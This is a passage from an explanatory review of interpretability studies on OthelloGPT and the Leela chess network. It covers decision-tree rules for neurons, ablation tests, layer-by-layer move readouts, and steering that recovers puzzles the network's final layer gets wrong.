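In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Aditya Singh and colleagues trained a probe for the board at layer 5, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three answers. The network therefore has no second copy of the board at that layer that a linear probe could read. If a compact procedure runs alongside the local rules, it must store its result in the removed directions or in some non-linear form.

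The two accounts also overlap. The condition for a legal move can be written out square by square as a list of 1,036 patterns. A network with one unit for each pattern would follow the exact rule of Othello and would also be a large collection of local rules. The accounts' predictions differ only where the network's rules are approximate, as with L1N421.

### Fitting decision trees to single units

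Singh and colleagues automated the search for local rules. They described each position with 320 yes-or-no facts. These recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's disc, whether it was the latest move, and whether that move flipped the disc there. For each unit, they trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the unit's activation from these facts. Each prediction could use at most four of them.

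The paths that end in a high activation can be read as rules. For example, a unit might be active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is the player's own. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units, or 45%. They did better than a sparse linear formula and a standard rule-learning program. The 45% may be too low, because some patterns are too long for the trees. For instance, a pattern for capturing three discs has to specify five squares, which are the empty square, the three discs and the disc at the far end. But the trees still leave almost 30% of the variation unexplained in a unit just above the threshold.

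#### Replacing and removing units

To find out whether the network uses these rules, the researchers replaced the well-described units with their trees while the rest of the network ran as usual. They compared the resulting move probabilities q with the original ones p in two ways. One was how often the highest-ranked moves were the legal ones, and the other was the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(m) · ln(p(m) / q(m))

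The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It stayed low, and accuracy stayed high. When the researchers instead removed the same units or fixed them at their average activation, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

The contrast shows that the trees preserve what matters about these units. However, the test was easier to pass because more than half the units in layer 5 did not qualify for replacement and kept working normally. The trees also received the true board as input, so they would have been right even if the network's own version of the board was wrong. The experiment supports the account of how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. It gives little evidence about how the network gets from the list of moves to the board, which was the subject of the 2024 claim about L1N421.

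#### A more specific prediction

If a unit detects that a move is legal along a certain diagonal, removing the unit should make that move less likely in positions where the diagonal makes it legal. The removal should have much less effect where the same move is legal because of a row. Singh and colleagues tested this for all 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose a target pattern and a control pattern, then removed the units whose trees respond to the target pattern. They examined positions, taken from 500 games, that contained only one of the two patterns.

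The researchers could not rely on accuracy alone because it can miss a large drop in a legal move's probability. If ten moves are legal, the network gives each a probability of about 10% and gives illegal moves almost none. A legal move that drops to 2% is still among the top ten, so it counts as correct. The researchers therefore also measured how often a move lost nearly all of its original probability.

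| Effect of removing the units | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Move keeps less than 10% of its probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move keeps less than 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Move keeps less than 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

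The network reacts as the trees predict, but the effect is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes it as about five to ten times stronger than in the control, which roughly matches the last three rows for the outer squares. For all 60 squares, the ratio is between three and four, and the average drop in probability is about twice that in the control. The researchers left out the 12 squares near the centre after seeing poor results there, so the figures for all 60 are the fairer test.

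The main weakness of the recovered algorithm is that it doesn't fully account for the moves. Even on the outer squares, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability after the researchers removed every unit thought to detect the pattern. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that don't follow local rules and that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the game.

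Two of the five researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this work extends it rather than independently replicating it. The combined evidence for local rules is good in the layers that choose legal moves. In the layers that compute the board, the evidence comes from a few worked examples, and a mixture of local rules and broader mechanisms looks more likely than either alone.

### Correct moves that Leela does not play

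A network can contain a working algorithm that doesn't determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues looked for this in Leela, using puzzles it gets wrong.

#### Reading a move from every layer

Leela turns activations into move probabilities only after its last layer. To see which move it would choose earlier, Sandmann and colleagues extended a method called the logit lens. In simplified form, each attention or feed-forward part of a layer adds its output to the activations h and rescales the sum:

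h′ = normalise(a · h + output)

where a is a constant. To read the network after layer 5, say, the researchers set the output of every later part to zero but keep the rescaling:

h′ = normalise(a · h)

Researchers then pass the result to the final calculation that produces the move probabilities. This readout adds no trained weights, which is an advantage because training a decoder to reproduce the final move would hide the disagreements they are looking for.

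The final calculation was designed for the last layer, so readings from earlier layers might be meaningless. Sandmann and colleagues checked by having the layers play chess against each other. Counting the 15 layers from 0, the reading after layer 0 was rated 609, layer 10 was rated 1082, layer 13 was rated 1670 and the full network was rated 2268. The early readings play poorly, but their steady improvement from layer to layer shows that they are not noise.

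In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at an earlier layer but not in its final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved ones, using filters similar to those of the original look-ahead study. They kept a puzzle only if Leela found all the later moves after the first was played for it. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead, although most of the correct moves were checks or captures.

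#### Did look-ahead find the correct move?

With 15 layers to choose from, a correct move could rank first at one of them by luck or through a simple pattern. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Probes, for instance, predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The override also often comes very late, since the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer's feed-forward part in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles.

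This shows that look-ahead is active, but it may not be why the network ranks the correct move first. To test whether it is, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the correct move first after its second-to-last layer. They cut the look-ahead connection in head L12H12, which runs from the third move's square to the first move's square.

| Connections the researchers cut | Correct move loses the top place |
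|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead clearly contributed in a substantial share of these puzzles, and the true share may be higher because the information can take other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles, the network still found the correct move after both cuts, so a local rule may have been enough.

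Leela's estimate of who will win gives another reason for caution. In forgotten puzzles, it gives the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles, even though the position is winning. Once someone has played the correct move, the estimate rises to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a position's value should be the average over the moves the network would play:

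value(position) ≈ Σ probability(m) · value(position after m)

The correct move has a probability of 16.9%, so it adds 12.8 percentage points to the winning chance. The contributions of all moves add up to 23.0%, close to the network's direct estimate. The low estimate is therefore consistent with the network's choice of move, and neither output reflects the win before the first move. The evidence supports the claim that the winning move ranks first in an earlier layer, which is weaker than Sandmann and colleagues' claim that the network solves these problems internally.

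#### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. They measured safety with some of Stockfish 8's scores, such as the one for the opponent's threats. For each layer's reading, they calculated how much its moves would change a score c on average:

preference = Σ probability(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attack.

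To find out whether this causes the override, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations most increases the full network's preference for a given score. They averaged it over 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess engines, so the puzzles did not influence the direction. They then added a multiple of it to the activations on all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α · (average size of h) · direction

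The best setting used the score for opponent threats at layer 13 with α = −0.5, so that the network gives less weight to reducing those threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. It also recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, with duplicates removed.

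As a control, the researchers steered along 50 random directions of the same size. They chose the strength for each direction on half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, as they had for the safety scores. The random directions helped far less, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network. The 71.7% still calls for some caution because Leela fails every puzzle in that collection, so steering could only improve its result there.

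#### Other explanations for the recovery

Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, so a general push towards bold moves would help even if it had nothing to do with an override. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Later layers had no correct answer to suppress in those puzzles, so at least part of the effect must come from such a push.

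The "safety" scores may also simply identify captures, checks and sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 Stockfish scores distinguishes such moves from others. Scores that did this better also tended to work better for steering (correlation 0.45). Three of the four safety scores worked better than this relationship predicts, so the type of move explains some of the effect but probably not all of it.

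Steering at layer 2 with a score for the vulnerability of the opponent's king was almost as effective, solving 92.1% of the general set. This is still consistent with a late override, because in the forgotten puzzles that recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 seems to work mainly by weakening the override in that final layer.

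The final layer might also be doing what it was trained to do. Leela learns to imitate the moves that its tree search favours, and the search could favour the safe move too. The researchers ran the search from training on the forgotten puzzles, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. The second-to-last layer matched the search's preferences more closely than the final layer did in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles. This was true in only 7.3% of solved puzzles, so the final layer usually helps. These results are good evidence that the forgotten puzzles are the network's own errors.

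The override is well supported, and the random directions and the search experiment rule out two simple explanations for it. A preference for safety is less certain as the cause, because the steering also makes play more aggressive in general. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements this preference. They could test the idea more directly by finding the responsible units in the last feed-forward part and removing only those.

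Whatever the cause, anyone who predicted Leela's moves by assuming that it looks ahead and plays the move it finds would be wrong in many of these 8,648 puzzles. Testing only on solved puzzles would never reveal these errors.

### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A simple probe does better on new positions than the same probe on a random network, and better than a guess from the input alone | A probe for Othello-GPT's board reaches 98.6%, against 80.3% from disc placement |
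| The network uses the information | Changing it changes the move as predicted, and control changes of similar size do not | Editing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board changes which moves it treats as legal |
| Researchers have identified the procedure | Its rules predict new positions, mistakes and interventions, cover most of the behaviour and do better than the strongest rival | The decision trees for Othello-GPT meet this standard only in part |
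| The procedure decides the move | The output follows the procedure's result even where other influences in the network favour a different move | Leela's look-ahead fails this test in many forgotten puzzles |
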